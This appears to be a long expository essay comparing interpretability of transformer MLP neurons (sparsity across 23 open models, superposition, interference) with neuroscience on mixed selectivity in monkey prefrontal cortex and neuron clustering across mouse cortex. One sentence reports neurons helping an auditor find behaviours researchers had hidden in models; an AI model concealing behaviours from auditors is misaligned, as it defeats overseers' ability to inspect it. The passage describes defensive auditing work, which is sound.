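Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The results for the four families without experts were as follows.

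| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The *share* of neurons that a model needed was smaller in larger models in all four families, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. The lower figure is still far above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the difference is that they left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. If that expert's neurons are included, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons in the same model. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them.

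Experts may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because a neuron inside an expert can't respond to tokens that the router sends elsewhere. In two other models with experts, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The post doesn't report this test for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. The study comes from little-known researchers, but it covers far more models than Goodfire's, and its main result is easy to check.

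### From readable neurons to a readable model

The number of neurons per token matters because an explanation has to combine them. A person reading one description per second would need more than three days without a break to cover the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for a single token. Cammarata proposes having AI agents do such work on a large scale, which is more realistic in 2026 than it was when researchers abandoned neurons. But the agents would still have to turn hundreds of thousands of descriptions into an explanation short enough to be useful.

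Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Researchers have no agreed way to calculate such a percentage. Hilton's figure is about how much of a model's working anyone can explain, so it doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, which is about whether a neuron has a nameable job. Jonas and Kording found the same gap with their microprocessor, where knowing every transistor did not explain the chip.

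Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier. Calling it a hunch was fairer in October than after the two November studies, which reported measurements and interventions, but his second criticism is harder to answer. Cammarata has since said that some readers took the claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

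Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He had already moved away from ambitious reverse engineering, the goal that neurons would serve. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda and seven colleagues, explained that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from that goal to problems where it could measure practical progress.

By that practical standard, neurons do fairly well. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried them as safety tools in open models, without further training. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's writing vector to the stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped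 an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

### Compression in the stream

Readable neurons and superposition could both exist in the same transformer, in different places. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained model without capacity to spare probably compresses features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. Linsefors gives four reasons:

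1. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference.
2. The stream has a much greater need for compression.
3. Correcting the errors that interference causes would probably cost more than it was worth.
4. A Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into components, called VPD, found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

The second reason follows from the architecture. Each layer has its own neurons, but all the layers write to one stream, which has far fewer coordinates than the model has neurons, so the neurons' writing vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. The fourth reason is suggestive, though the number of components depends on how the method separates them.

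Interference in the stream can be large even when each overlap is tiny. Suppose the stream has 4,096 coordinates and neurons write along random directions. Two such directions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. A later neuron that reads a single signal of strength 1 might also pick up traces from 10,000 other active neurons. These traces have random signs and partly cancel, but their sum would still typically be about √10,000 × 0.016, or 1.6, which is larger than the signal. A trained network has to reduce this noise by keeping fewer neurons strongly active or by using directions that are not random.

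Turner and colleagues argue that this makes a model hard to read even with perfect units. The direct connection between two neurons is the overlap between what the first writes and what the second reads. A large overlap may be part of how the model works, or it may be a side effect of crowding, like the interference weights in the toy model. Anthropic had found that many connections between dictionary features in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, because the two connected features were never active together. An investigator reading only the weights would have mistaken some of these connections for working parts of the model.

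Linsefors has to explain how a model can store more facts than it has neurons. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that a model might recall a fact through a combination of neurons for related concepts. Whether this is superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If each fact is a feature, a model that stores more facts than it has neurons uses superposition by definition. If only the concepts are features, the model may have a neuron for each and combine them to represent facts, just as a few thousand words can form any number of sentences. Linsefors doubts that superposition is a useful concept in practice.

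### What remains of the third premise

The general claim that networks lack natural units now looks wrong for MLP layers. An investigator can list their neurons before knowing what any of them does, and the architecture fixes the neurons' axes. Interventions have tied some neurons to functions. Most have a main role that somebody can describe, if the role can include related functions and the description only has to cover strong activations. Leaving out weaker activations is a serious limitation, but biologists make similar allowances when they call a patch of cortex a face area even though some of its cells respond to clocks and apples.

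Neurons also provide reference points for directions in the residual stream. Rotating the stream rotates every neuron's reading and writing vectors with it, so the overlaps between them stay the same. An investigator can therefore describe a direction by the neurons that write and read it, without using the stream's arbitrary coordinates. There are more of these vectors than the stream has dimensions, so they do not form a basis, and crowding still complicates reading the connections between neurons.

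The neurons' main weakness compared with a gene locus is still the difficulty of matching them between separately trained models. But a neuron's number keeps its meaning in exact copies of a model and also in versions trained further for a particular purpose. Shone and Dunlap compared such versions with their originals neuron by neuron and found that the further training reused functions the neurons already had. An investigator who has described the original model's neurons therefore has a head start on the models trained from it.

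## Mixed selectivity in the monkey prefrontal cortex

Physiologists who record from the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and working memory, also found that single neurons were hard to interpret on their own. When monkeys learn a demanding task, about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal cells become involved in it. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) point out in *Why neurons mix* that if each cell had only one job, a monkey would run out of cells after two or three tasks. They conclude that many of these cells do several things, and that the activity of any one of them means nothing by itself.

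Fusi and colleagues argue that mixed selectivity is useful because it lets other neurons compute decisions that they could not compute from neurons that each respond to only one task variable.

### Four points and sixteen decisions

Suppose an animal hears a tone that is loud or soft while it sees a light that is bright or dim. Neuron A is active (1) when the tone is loud and silent (0) when it is soft. Neuron B is active when the light is bright and silent when it is dim. Both are pure cells, because each responds to only one variable. If we plot A's activity against B's, the four combinations of tone and light fall at the corners of a square.

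In the simplest model of how another neuron responds to this activity, called a linear readout, the neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total is above a threshold. On the square, the weights and threshold define a line, and the neuron fires for the corners on one side of it.

There are 16 ways to choose which corners make the neuron fire, and a line can produce 14 of them. The exceptions are "exactly one of the two" (exclusive-or) and its opposite, "both or neither". To fire when exactly one input is 1, the neuron needs weights on A and B that are each above the threshold t. It also has to stay silent when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. But then the two weights add up to more than 2t, which is at least t, so the neuron also fires when both inputs are 1.

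Now add a third neuron to the square, one that responds to both variables:

| Tone and light | A | B | Sum neuron (A + B) | Product neuron (A × B) | A + B − 2 × product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soft, dim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| loud, dim | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| soft, bright | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| loud, bright | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The sum neuron has linear mixed selectivity, so adding it doesn't let the readout make any new decisions. Giving it a weight of 3 has the same effect as adding 3 to the weights on A and B. In the three-dimensional space of the neurons' activity, the four points still lie on a plane.

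The product neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity. It lifts one point off the plane, so the four points become the corners of a tetrahedron. Applying a threshold of ½ to the last column of the table gives "exactly one of the two". The other 15 decisions are possible too, because the readout can choose its threshold and its weights on A and B to get the first three rows right, then choose its weight on the product neuron to get the fourth right.

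Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) describe a drawback of this flexibility in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*. When neurons mix variables nonlinearly, a readout learned in one situation may fail in another. In the example, A and the product neuron behave identically in bright light. A readout that learned to detect loud tones in bright light might therefore rely on the product neuron and fail in dim light, where that neuron is always silent. Nonlinear mixing can also make a code more sensitive to noise.

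Monkeys can solve problems of this kind. In *From sensory to perceptual manifolds*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) analysed 93 neurons from V2, an early visual area, in two monkeys that had to report whether an illusory edge made by moving dots tilted left or right. Three two-valued properties of the motion determined the tilt, and changing any one of them reversed it, so no linear readout of the three properties could give the answer. The neurons' activity spanned seven dimensions, the most that eight stimuli allow, and a linear readout of that activity could separate the tilts. Information about the tilt appeared about 30 milliseconds after information about the three properties, as one would expect if the brain computes the tilt from them.

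### The memory experiment

*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* by Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) contains the best-known evidence from the prefrontal cortex. They analysed recordings of 237 neurons in two monkeys. In each trial, the monkey saw two pictures, one at a time, with a delay after each, and had to remember the pictures and their order. In some blocks of trials, it then had a recognition test, in which it saw another pair of pictures and had to indicate whether they matched the original sequence. In other blocks, it had a recall test, in which it saw three pictures and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order.

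Each sequence had two different pictures from a set of four, which gave 12 possible sequences. With two kinds of test, there were 24 conditions.

Rigotti and colleagues wanted to know how many dimensions the neurons' activity spanned across these conditions. They estimated this by counting how many ways of dividing the conditions into two groups a linear readout could learn. This count grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For each division, they trained a readout on some trials and tested it on others, so a readout that had learned only the noise would fail. Counting the directions in which the activity varied would not have worked, because neurons are noisy. In the four-point example, noise would push the points slightly off the plane and make a two-dimensional code look three-dimensional.

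There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to divide 24 conditions into two groups. A readout can learn all of them if the activity has the maximum dimensionality, which is 24 because Fusi and colleagues count the offset from zero as one dimension. Pure cells could supply only eight dimensions: three for the first picture, three for the second, one for the kind of test and one for the offset. Eight dimensions would allow at most about 780,000 divisions, less than 5% of the total, according to the standard formula that also gives the 14 decisions for the square.

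The recorded activity reached the maximum, but Shi and colleagues note that it did so only after Rigotti and colleagues enlarged the population by resampling the recorded cells. This step assumes that the unrecorded cells were about as varied as the recorded ones. A simulated population of pure cells with the same amount of noise stayed below the maximum, so resampling alone can't explain the result.

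Rigotti and colleagues also tested whether the population carried information that an analysis of single cells would miss. For one variable at a time, such as the kind of test, they altered the data so that no cell's average firing distinguished between the variable's values. They could still decode the variable from the whole population. This is possible because opposite effects can cancel out in a cell's average. A cell might fire more before a recall test than before a recognition test if the first picture was a flower, and less if it was a car. Other cells indicate which picture the monkey saw, so the kind of test can be decoded from the cells together.

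### Fewer dimensions on error trials

The monkeys seem to use this high dimensionality, because the dimensionality of their prefrontal activity fell when they made mistakes. Rigotti and colleagues could still identify both pictures with high accuracy from the activity on those trials, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten them. The fall came from the nonlinear part of the mixing. Fusi and colleagues infer that the pictures were still in memory, but in a form that later neurons could not use to choose the right response.

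*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a related result in mice that had to combine two cues to decide which way to turn, a version of the exclusive-or problem. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, the average cell carried 86% less information about the combination on error trials than on correct trials. The mice took about as long on both, which makes it less likely that they had stopped paying attention.

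Both results are correlations. The experimenters didn't remove the nonlinear mixing and leave everything else in place, so some other failure could have caused both the mistakes and the loss of dimensions. Drug experiments come a little closer to a causal test. Fusi and colleagues cite one in which a moderate dose of amphetamine enhanced the high-dimensional part of prefrontal activity and a higher dose reduced it, but amphetamine also changes many other things in the brain.

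### Why mixing is not superposition

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats mixed selectivity as a notion similar to polysemanticity and superposition, and suggests that neuroscientists might benefit from using sparse autoencoders. The comparison is natural, since in both fields a researcher finds neurons that respond to several things. But the prefrontal recordings and the toy model that arranged five features in a pentagon are almost opposite cases:

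| | Prefrontal recordings | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| What the system represents | three task variables | five features |
| How many are present at once | all three, on every trial | rarely more than one |
| Neurons or hidden dimensions available | 237 neurons | two dimensions |
| Benefit | a linear readout can make more decisions | the network can store more features |
| Cost | what a readout learns may not carry over | features interfere |

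The kind of mixing also differs. Each hidden coordinate of the pentagon network is a weighted sum of the features, like the sum neuron in the four-point example. Superposition therefore needs only linear mixing, which doesn't increase the number of decisions a linear readout can make. The benefit that Rigotti and colleagues measured requires nonlinear mixing. The product neuron in the four-point example provides this without any crowding, since there are three neurons for two variables.

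*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) gives an example that has this benefit without superposition. Imagine a separate neuron for each combination of colour and shape, such as one for black circles. A later neuron could then fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles, which solves the exclusive-or problem. In Olah's terms, every neuron in the code is monosemantic because it stands for one thing, but a physiologist who varied colour and shape separately would call the same neurons nonlinearly mixed.

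Whether a cell counts as mixed therefore depends on the experimenter's list of variables. Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward. It is mixed with respect to those two variables but may be pure with respect to the value of an action, which combines them. The dimensionality of the population doesn't depend on the choice of variables, because it is a property of the points. This makes it more robust than a count of mixed cells, although it still depends on which conditions the experimenter includes.

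Olah also explains why neurons have less room for superposition when the variables they represent can combine freely. Ten neurons that are each on or off have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns of activity. If features can occur in any combination, every combination needs its own pattern, so ten neurons can represent only ten features. If only one feature occurs at a time, they can represent about a thousand, though recovering them takes a nonlinear step. Almost any combination of pictures and test could occur in the monkeys' task, so it is close to the least favourable case for superposition.

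Nonlinear mixed selectivity and superposition can occur in the same neuron. Each neuron in Hänni and colleagues' AND network is nonlinearly mixed, because it responds to combinations of its inputs, and takes part in superposition, because the network computes more ANDs than it has neurons. Someone who recorded from such a neuron while varying only two of its input features would see a product neuron and could not tell that it also responded to dozens of other features.

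The prefrontal recordings have the same limitation. Activity in 24 conditions can span at most 24 dimensions, so the recordings can't show whether the same cells also help represent thousands of rarer things. To find out, researchers would need a different kind of test, one that establishes what the features are and whether they outnumber the neurons. These neurons do have mixed selectivity, but that doesn't imply that the cortex uses superposition.

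Mixed selectivity may arise without serving a purpose. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* examined a model whose 1,000 neurons have fixed, random connections to one another, so that only the readout learns. Mixed selectivity appeared in 99.9% of the neurons. Fusi and colleagues regard random connections as an efficient way for a brain to increase the dimensionality of its representations, but the result also means that we should expect mixed cells in a randomly connected network whether or not they are useful.

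Superposition requires that individual features can be read back, and there is also evidence that some kinds of mixing make this harder. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis by Orhan and Ma (2015) of how accurately two stimuli can be recovered from neurons that average their responses to them. In their simulations, this averaging reduced accuracy more than cutting the neurons' response strength in half did. The analysis doesn't cover readouts that use a threshold to remove interference, as the toy models of superposition do, so it doesn't show that superposition would fail in the cortex. It does show that mixing that helps with decisions about combinations can make the individual stimuli harder to recover.

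### Simpler codes in the same region

Other recordings from the prefrontal cortex look much more orderly than those of Rigotti and colleagues. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same or different. Some cells responded to just one of number, the order of the numbers or the decision, while others responded to mixtures. The population represented the decision in a few dimensions that did not depend on which numbers the monkey had seen, and a readout of the decision also worked for new pairs of numbers.

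*Compositional architecture* reports a similarly simple arrangement in monkeys that had to remember a location and then either look at it or avoid looking at it. The memory of the location occupied largely the same few dimensions in both tasks, and the identity of the task occupied dimensions at right angles to them. This is close to the square in the four-point example, where each variable has its own direction. In *Building Compositional Tasks with Shared Neural Subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that the brain assembles several tasks from shared components.

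These studies limit the claim that prefrontal activity is high-dimensional, but they don't contradict the memory experiment. Fusi and colleagues say that simple tasks produce low-dimensional activity however many neurons one records, and that pure cells are best when a decision depends on a single variable. The region may use different codes for different tasks, or both an orderly code and a mixed one at once. A population can have a strong, simple component that generalizes well and weaker nonlinear components that add dimensions.

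Researchers also disagree about whether the cells form groups. A categorical population contains groups of neurons with similar response profiles, whereas the profiles in what Kaufman and colleagues call a category-free population vary without forming distinct clusters. Either kind of population can span few dimensions or many, so this question is separate from dimensionality. If the cells do form groups, investigators trying to reverse engineer the cortex could describe units smaller than a region and larger than a cell.

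In August 2026 the Picower Institute at MIT announced evidence for such groups in the prefrontal cortex of mice. Yuma Osako and colleagues had published the work in *Nature Neuroscience*. A preprint with the same task, brain areas and main finding, *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, calls the task "delayed match-to-sample with delayed report". It ran in four steps:

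1. The mouse heard a high or low tone.
2. It waited, and had to remember the tone.
3. It heard a second tone and had to judge whether the two were the same.
4. It waited again before it could report the answer, and had to remember what it planned to do.

The researchers recorded thousands of neurons in the prefrontal and parietal cortex and grouped them by activity. One prefrontal cluster held the memory of the tone during the first wait and the plan of action during the second. Parietal neurons seemed to store only the tone. The preprint also describes some clusters as processing incoming stimuli and others as maintaining memories.

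Osako and colleagues interpret the prefrontal cluster as a reusable module whose one operation is to hold in memory whatever the task requires. The cluster is evidence against the view that every prefrontal cell has its own arbitrary mixture of variables. But it isn't evidence for pure cells, because a neuron that carries the tone and later the plan is mixed with respect to those two variables. The neuron looks pure only if the variable is defined as "being held in memory". Olah's example of the black circle depends on definitions in the same way.

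So far, the causal evidence comes only from artificial networks trained to reproduce the neural activity, where silencing particular clusters disrupted particular operations. The researchers plan to inhibit the clusters in mice next. Until they do, the clusters are groups of cells with similar activity, and nobody knows whether the mouse depends on each one for a single operation. The finding also comes from a different species and a much simpler task than the memory experiment, so the monkey cells might not have formed such groups.

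A cluster of neurons may be a real group without specializing in a particular variable. Kaufman and colleagues describe an older study that recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a lower part of the frontal lobe, in rats performing a task about choosing rewards. The neurons fell into clear clusters, but every variable the researchers examined could be decoded from every cluster.

### From a region to a geometry

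Before anyone knew what these neurons did, anatomists had divided the prefrontal cortex into areas by how the tissue looked under a microscope. Physiologists used those borders to decide where to put electrodes, but the borders may not mark functional units. Petrova (2026), in *New maps of brain activity challenge century-old anatomical boundaries*, reports that activity in the mouse prefrontal cortex follows the flow of information better than it follows tissue structure. However, a thesis by Wang reports that anatomically distinct parts of the monkey prefrontal cortex specialize in sensory input, in storing memories and in retrieving them. Physiologists could also treat single neurons as units, but they singled out each neuron only because an electrode happened to be next to it.

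Recordings during a task showed that the cells' activity was related to the task's variables, and the error trials linked their combined activity to behaviour. This evidence is weaker than that for the fly's compass, where researchers could block one cell type and watch the bump of activity change. No one can yet block "nonlinear mixing", because it is a property of the pattern of activity across the cells and has no location or gene of its own.

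Rigotti and colleagues found a population code within the prefrontal cortex that a list of single-cell descriptions would not have revealed. An investigator who starts from this region therefore has to work in activation space, as with a layer of an artificial network, but with far fewer neurons.

Fusi and colleagues describe each cortical neuron as nearly unique in its responses, so a neuron in one monkey may have no counterpart in another. They also note that, in sensory areas, the distances between the population's responses to different stimuli are often similar across individuals and even across species. Researchers could use these distances to compare two animals without pairing their neurons. This comparison becomes less reliable if the neurons use superposition, because *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* proves that the distances then depend on how a system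 packs its features as well as on which features it has. Two brains with identical features could therefore look less alike by this measure than two that share only some of them.

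## Specialists and generalists across 43 regions of mouse cortex

The monkey recordings came from one part of the brain, so they don't show whether neurons elsewhere are equally mixed, or whether they form groups. Neuroscientists have argued about this for years. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a packed session at the 2023 Cosyne conference, where some attendees defended the idea that neurons specialize, and others, including the organizer Lorenzo Posani, thought specialized neurons were exceptions.

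Posani, Wang and colleagues compared regions across the whole mouse cortex in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*. They posted the first version in November 2024, and *Nature* published the final one in July 2026 as *Rarely categorical and highly separable*. "Rarely categorical" means that the neurons within a region seldom fall into separate groups, each with its own response profile. "Highly separable" means that a linear readout of a region's activity can distinguish almost any two sets of the situations the region represents.

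### One task and eight variables

The recordings came from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members all train mice on the same task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) presents the full set. The 2024 preprint used 13,733 neurons from 43 cortical regions. The final version used more than 14,000, from about 180 recording sessions according to the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's *The Brain as a Network of Meaning*.

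In each trial, an image appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water. The image appeared on the left 80% of the time in some blocks of trials and 20% of the time in others, so a mouse could also use its recent experience to guess the side.

Posani and colleagues described each trial with eight variables: the kind of block, the side of the image, its contrast, the mouse's choice, the outcome, the speed of the wheel, whisker movement and licking. They then modelled each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of these variables:

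y(t) ≈ β₁(t)x₁(t) + … + β₈(t)x₈(t)

Here y(t) is the neuron's activity at time t, after subtracting its average at that point in a trial and rescaling. Each x is one of the variables, and each β is how strongly the neuron responds to that variable at that moment.

A trial had 100 time steps, so fitting each of the eight variables' β separately at every step would take 800 numbers per neuron, which is too many for noisy data. The researchers instead built every β from the same five time courses, which left 40 numbers per neuron, one for each combination of variable and time course. They then summed each β over the trial to give each neuron a profile of eight numbers. A neuron with a large number for whisking and numbers near zero for the other variables would be a whisking specialist.

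The model explained an average of 16% of the variance in a neuron's activity on trials not used for fitting, so the profiles describe a small part of what these neurons do. Posani and colleagues also excluded neurons whose activity the eight variables barely helped to predict.

### How to tell a group from a long cloud

Eight numbers describe each neuron, so a region's neurons form a cloud of points in eight-dimensional space. If the neurons belong to separate types, the cloud should break up into clumps. Posani and colleagues looked for clumps with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups. They tried every number of groups from 3 to 20 and kept the best division.

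They judged each division by its silhouette score. If a is a neuron's average distance from the other neurons in its group and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other group, the neuron's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. A neuron with a = 2 and b = 8 scores 0.75 and clearly belongs in its group, while one with a = 4 and b = 5 scores 0.2 and is close to the border between the two groups. A region's score is the average over its neurons.

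K-means always returns groups, even when the data has none. If the cloud of neurons is long and thin, for example because neurons vary a lot in their response to whisking and little in anything else, k-means cuts it into segments that can look like types. To allow for this, the researchers generated 100 clouds of artificial neurons, each from a single Gaussian with the same average, spread and correlations between variables as the real cloud, but no clumps. They ran the same procedure on each and measured how many standard deviations the real score was above the artificial ones.

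Posani and colleagues show detailed results for two regions, the primary visual cortex and a prefrontal region called the dorsal anterior cingulate. Sorting the neurons by group produces convincing stripes in both, but some of the stripes also appear in the artificial data. Only the visual cortex scored significantly higher than its artificial counterparts.

### Three regions with groups

The test required at least 50 usable neurons, and only about 20 of the 43 regions had that many. Three of them passed after correction for the number of tests: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex, and the part of the primary touch cortex that represents the forelimb. Five other parts of the primary touch cortex failed, so groups aren't a general property of primary sensory areas either.

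A non-significant result can mean that a region has no groups or that too few neurons were recorded to detect them. The stronger evidence is a trend across regions. An earlier study had ranked the areas of mouse cortex from sensory to cognitive, based on how their connections run. Clustering was weaker in regions nearer the cognitive end, with a correlation of −0.63 between clustering and rank. The correlation was nearly the same, −0.62, when the analysis used each neuron's average firing in 16 combinations of circumstances instead of the eight-variable model.

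The groups in the three regions don't match the usual idea of a specialist. In the primary visual cortex, for example, two groups responded mainly to the kind of block, two to whisking, and one to a combination of the image's side, its contrast and the mouse's choice. A physiologist looking for types of visual neuron would not have predicted most of these. According to the preprint, the groups are not well separated even here.

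The clustering test shows that there is usually no natural boundary between one kind of neuron and the next. *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, presents this result as a victory for generalist neurons over specialists, but that is a different question. A cloud without clumps can still contain some neurons that respond to only one variable, alongside others with every degree of mixture, and a tight clump can consist of mixed neurons, like the visual group that combines side, contrast and choice.

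### Order between regions

Differences between regions are easier to find. Posani and colleagues averaged the profiles of all the neurons in each region and compared the averages. Regions with stronger anatomical connections to each other tended to have more similar average profiles. The correlation was modest (0.45), but the connection map came from different animals and a different method, so the analysis did not guarantee any agreement.

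Anatomists group the regions of mouse cortex into six modules, such as the visual and prefrontal modules. Posani and colleagues then pooled neurons from regions in the same module, using only regions that had failed the clustering test, and ran the test again. Groups appeared in the somatomotor module, about 7 standard deviations above the artificial data, and in the medial module, about 5 above, but not in the prefrontal or lateral modules. Groups also appeared when the researchers pooled all the unclustered regions of the cortex.

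The larger samples could explain part of this increase. With four times as many neurons, artificial scores vary roughly half as much, so the same small degree of clustering lies about twice as many standard deviations above them. But sample size does not explain why regional averages follow the connections. The final study also reports that a neuron's module can be predicted from its responses with "surprising accuracy", in the words of the Zuckerman Institute, which gives no figure.

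This is compatible with the lack of groups inside a region. Posani compares it to a map of voters, where whole districts lean one way but neighbours disagree. Someone who knew a voter's opinions on eight issues could often guess the district, even though no opinion was unique to it and its residents did not fall into distinct groups.

### Why clusters limit dimensionality

The second half of the study measures what a region's neurons can represent together. The researchers reduced four variables to two values each: the side of the image, its contrast, the kind of block and the amount of whisking. This gave 16 conditions, each with its own average pattern of activity across a region's neurons. They left out the mouse's choice because well-trained mice rarely choose wrongly when the block and the image favour the same side, so some combinations hardly ever occurred.

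They measured the dimensionality of the 16 patterns with the participation ratio, which is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along each independent direction. If three directions have equal variance, the ratio is 3. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, it is 100/66, or about 1.5, because one direction has most of the variance.

The participation ratio rose from sensory to cognitive regions, with a correlation of 0.75, and regions with more clustering had lower ratios. In the extreme case, if a region had 1,000 neurons in four groups and all the neurons in a group responded identically, the region would in effect have four neurons, so its activity could span at most four dimensions.

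Real groups are looser than that, so Posani and colleagues worked out the general case. In their model, each neuron's response to a condition is the sum of a random part that it shares with the rest of its group and a random part of its own. The shared part has a variance of 1 and the individual part has a variance of σ². With k groups, M conditions and many neurons, the participation ratio is

PR = M × k(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²)

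With 16 conditions, the formula gives these values:

| | Identical neurons within a group (σ = 0) | Individual part as large as the shared part (σ = 1) | Individual part twice as large (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 groups | 3.0 | 7.8 | 13.7 |
| 8 groups | 5.1 | 10.4 | 14.7 |

The number of groups has a large effect when neurons within a group are identical, but almost none when they are diverse. The researchers treat these values as upper limits because the model places the groups at random, and any further structure in the responses would lower the ratio.

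They then estimated k, σ and M for each region and compared the formula's predictions with the measured ratios. The correlation was 0.72, and the best-fit line had a slope of 1.03 (standard error 0.28). A slope of 1 would mean that measured ratios rise by the same amount as predicted ones, so the formula fits, but the data could not rule out a slope of 0.6 or 1.5.

The fit is also weaker evidence about clustering than it appears, because M varied between regions. Some regions did not distinguish all 16 conditions, so Posani and colleagues merged any conditions that a classifier could not tell apart and counted what remained. The count ranged from 5 in the part of the touch cortex that represents the nose to 16 in the secondary motor cortex. This count alone correlated with the measured ratio at 0.81. Regions higher in the ranking may therefore have higher dimensionality largely because they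 distinguish more of the task's conditions.

### Almost every split is readable

The researchers also measured dimensionality by testing what a linear classifier could read out, much as Rigotti and colleagues did for the monkeys. They randomly divided the conditions that a region distinguished into two equal sets, trained the classifier to report which set a trial belonged to, and tested it on other trials. They did this for 200 random divisions per region. To make the regions comparable, they resampled each region's neurons to a population of 640.

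In almost every region, the classifier succeeded on more than 90% of the divisions. Sensory and cognitive regions did about equally well. "Highly separable" in the title refers to this result, and Posani and colleagues were surprised that it held everywhere. In an artificial network that passes signals in one direction, only the last layer needs such flexibility. They suggest that the cortex needs it throughout because its neurons are heavily connected in loops, and such a network often has to combine its previous state with new input.

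The scoring was generous in two ways. First, the researchers merged indistinguishable conditions before scoring, so a region that separates 5 conditions can score as high as one that separates 16, although the region with 5 supports far fewer decisions. Second, a division counted as readable if the classifier was right about two thirds of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. In the example of the tone and the light, no line can separate "exactly one of the two" from the other cases, but a line can get three of the four corners right, or 75%. A classifier might not find that line, and single trials are too noisy to demand perfection, but passing this threshold doesn't prove that a region's activity fully separates the two sets.

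### The studies that found specialized groups

Some earlier researchers found clear groups of neurons where Posani and colleagues would expect none. According to The Transmitter, defenders of specialization cite a 2019 *Nature* paper and a 2021 *eLife* paper that supports it. Both papers reported neurons in rat frontal cortex that respond to particular decision variables, such as confidence and reward. According to its title, the *Nature* paper found that frontal neuron types "categorically encode single decision variables".

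Liam Paninski, a senior author of the 2026 study, suspects that sampling skewed earlier results toward specialized neurons. Studies of these neurons have typically used a single electrode, he says, and can miss quieter neighbours that respond to many things. The probes used by the International Brain Laboratory have many electrodes and pick up more of them. Fusi, the other senior author, adds that neuroscientists spent decades "discarding all neurons whose responses could not be understood". Either practice would make a region look more specialized than it is.

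Two other explanations are less convincing. One is that the earlier researchers mistook a long cloud for separate groups, but the 2019 paper included its own test against artificial data, which inspired the one Posani and colleagues used. The other is that the two teams described neurons differently. But when Posani and colleagues used average firing in each condition, as the 2019 paper did, clustering still declined from sensory to cognitive regions.

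The studies also differ in species, region and task. Both earlier studies recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats. In the 2024 preprint, only one subdivision of that region seems to have had enough neurons for the clustering test. The mouse task also had no measure of confidence and only one size of reward, so it could not have revealed groups of neurons that differ in how they respond to either. Earlier work had been inconsistent in other regions too, and a 2014 study of the rat parietal cortex found no groups. Posani and colleagues could compare regions fairly because they kept the species and task the same. Their result doesn't refute a finding about another species doing a different task, so the orbitofrontal cortex may be a real exception.

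### One task, one species and unsorted cells

Posani and colleagues consider the simplicity of the task the main limitation of their study. The mice had practised one task for a long time. In simulations the researchers cite, artificial networks needed their neurons to form groups for complex tasks but not for simple ones. Mice that had to switch between several tasks might show more groups than these did.

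The choice of variables has a similar effect. Two groups of neurons that overlap on eight variables can separate on a ninth. The image in this task varied only in its side and contrast, so the study could not test whether neurons in the visual cortex form groups according to the shapes or movements they respond to most. It would also have missed a mouse equivalent of the macaque face patches, because the mice saw no faces. The finding that neurons do not form groups with respect to *this task* is much narrower than the claim that "most neurons are jacks-of-all-trades".

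Whether the result applies to humans is unknown. Fusi's group is working with Ueli Rutishauser's group at Caltech to find out.

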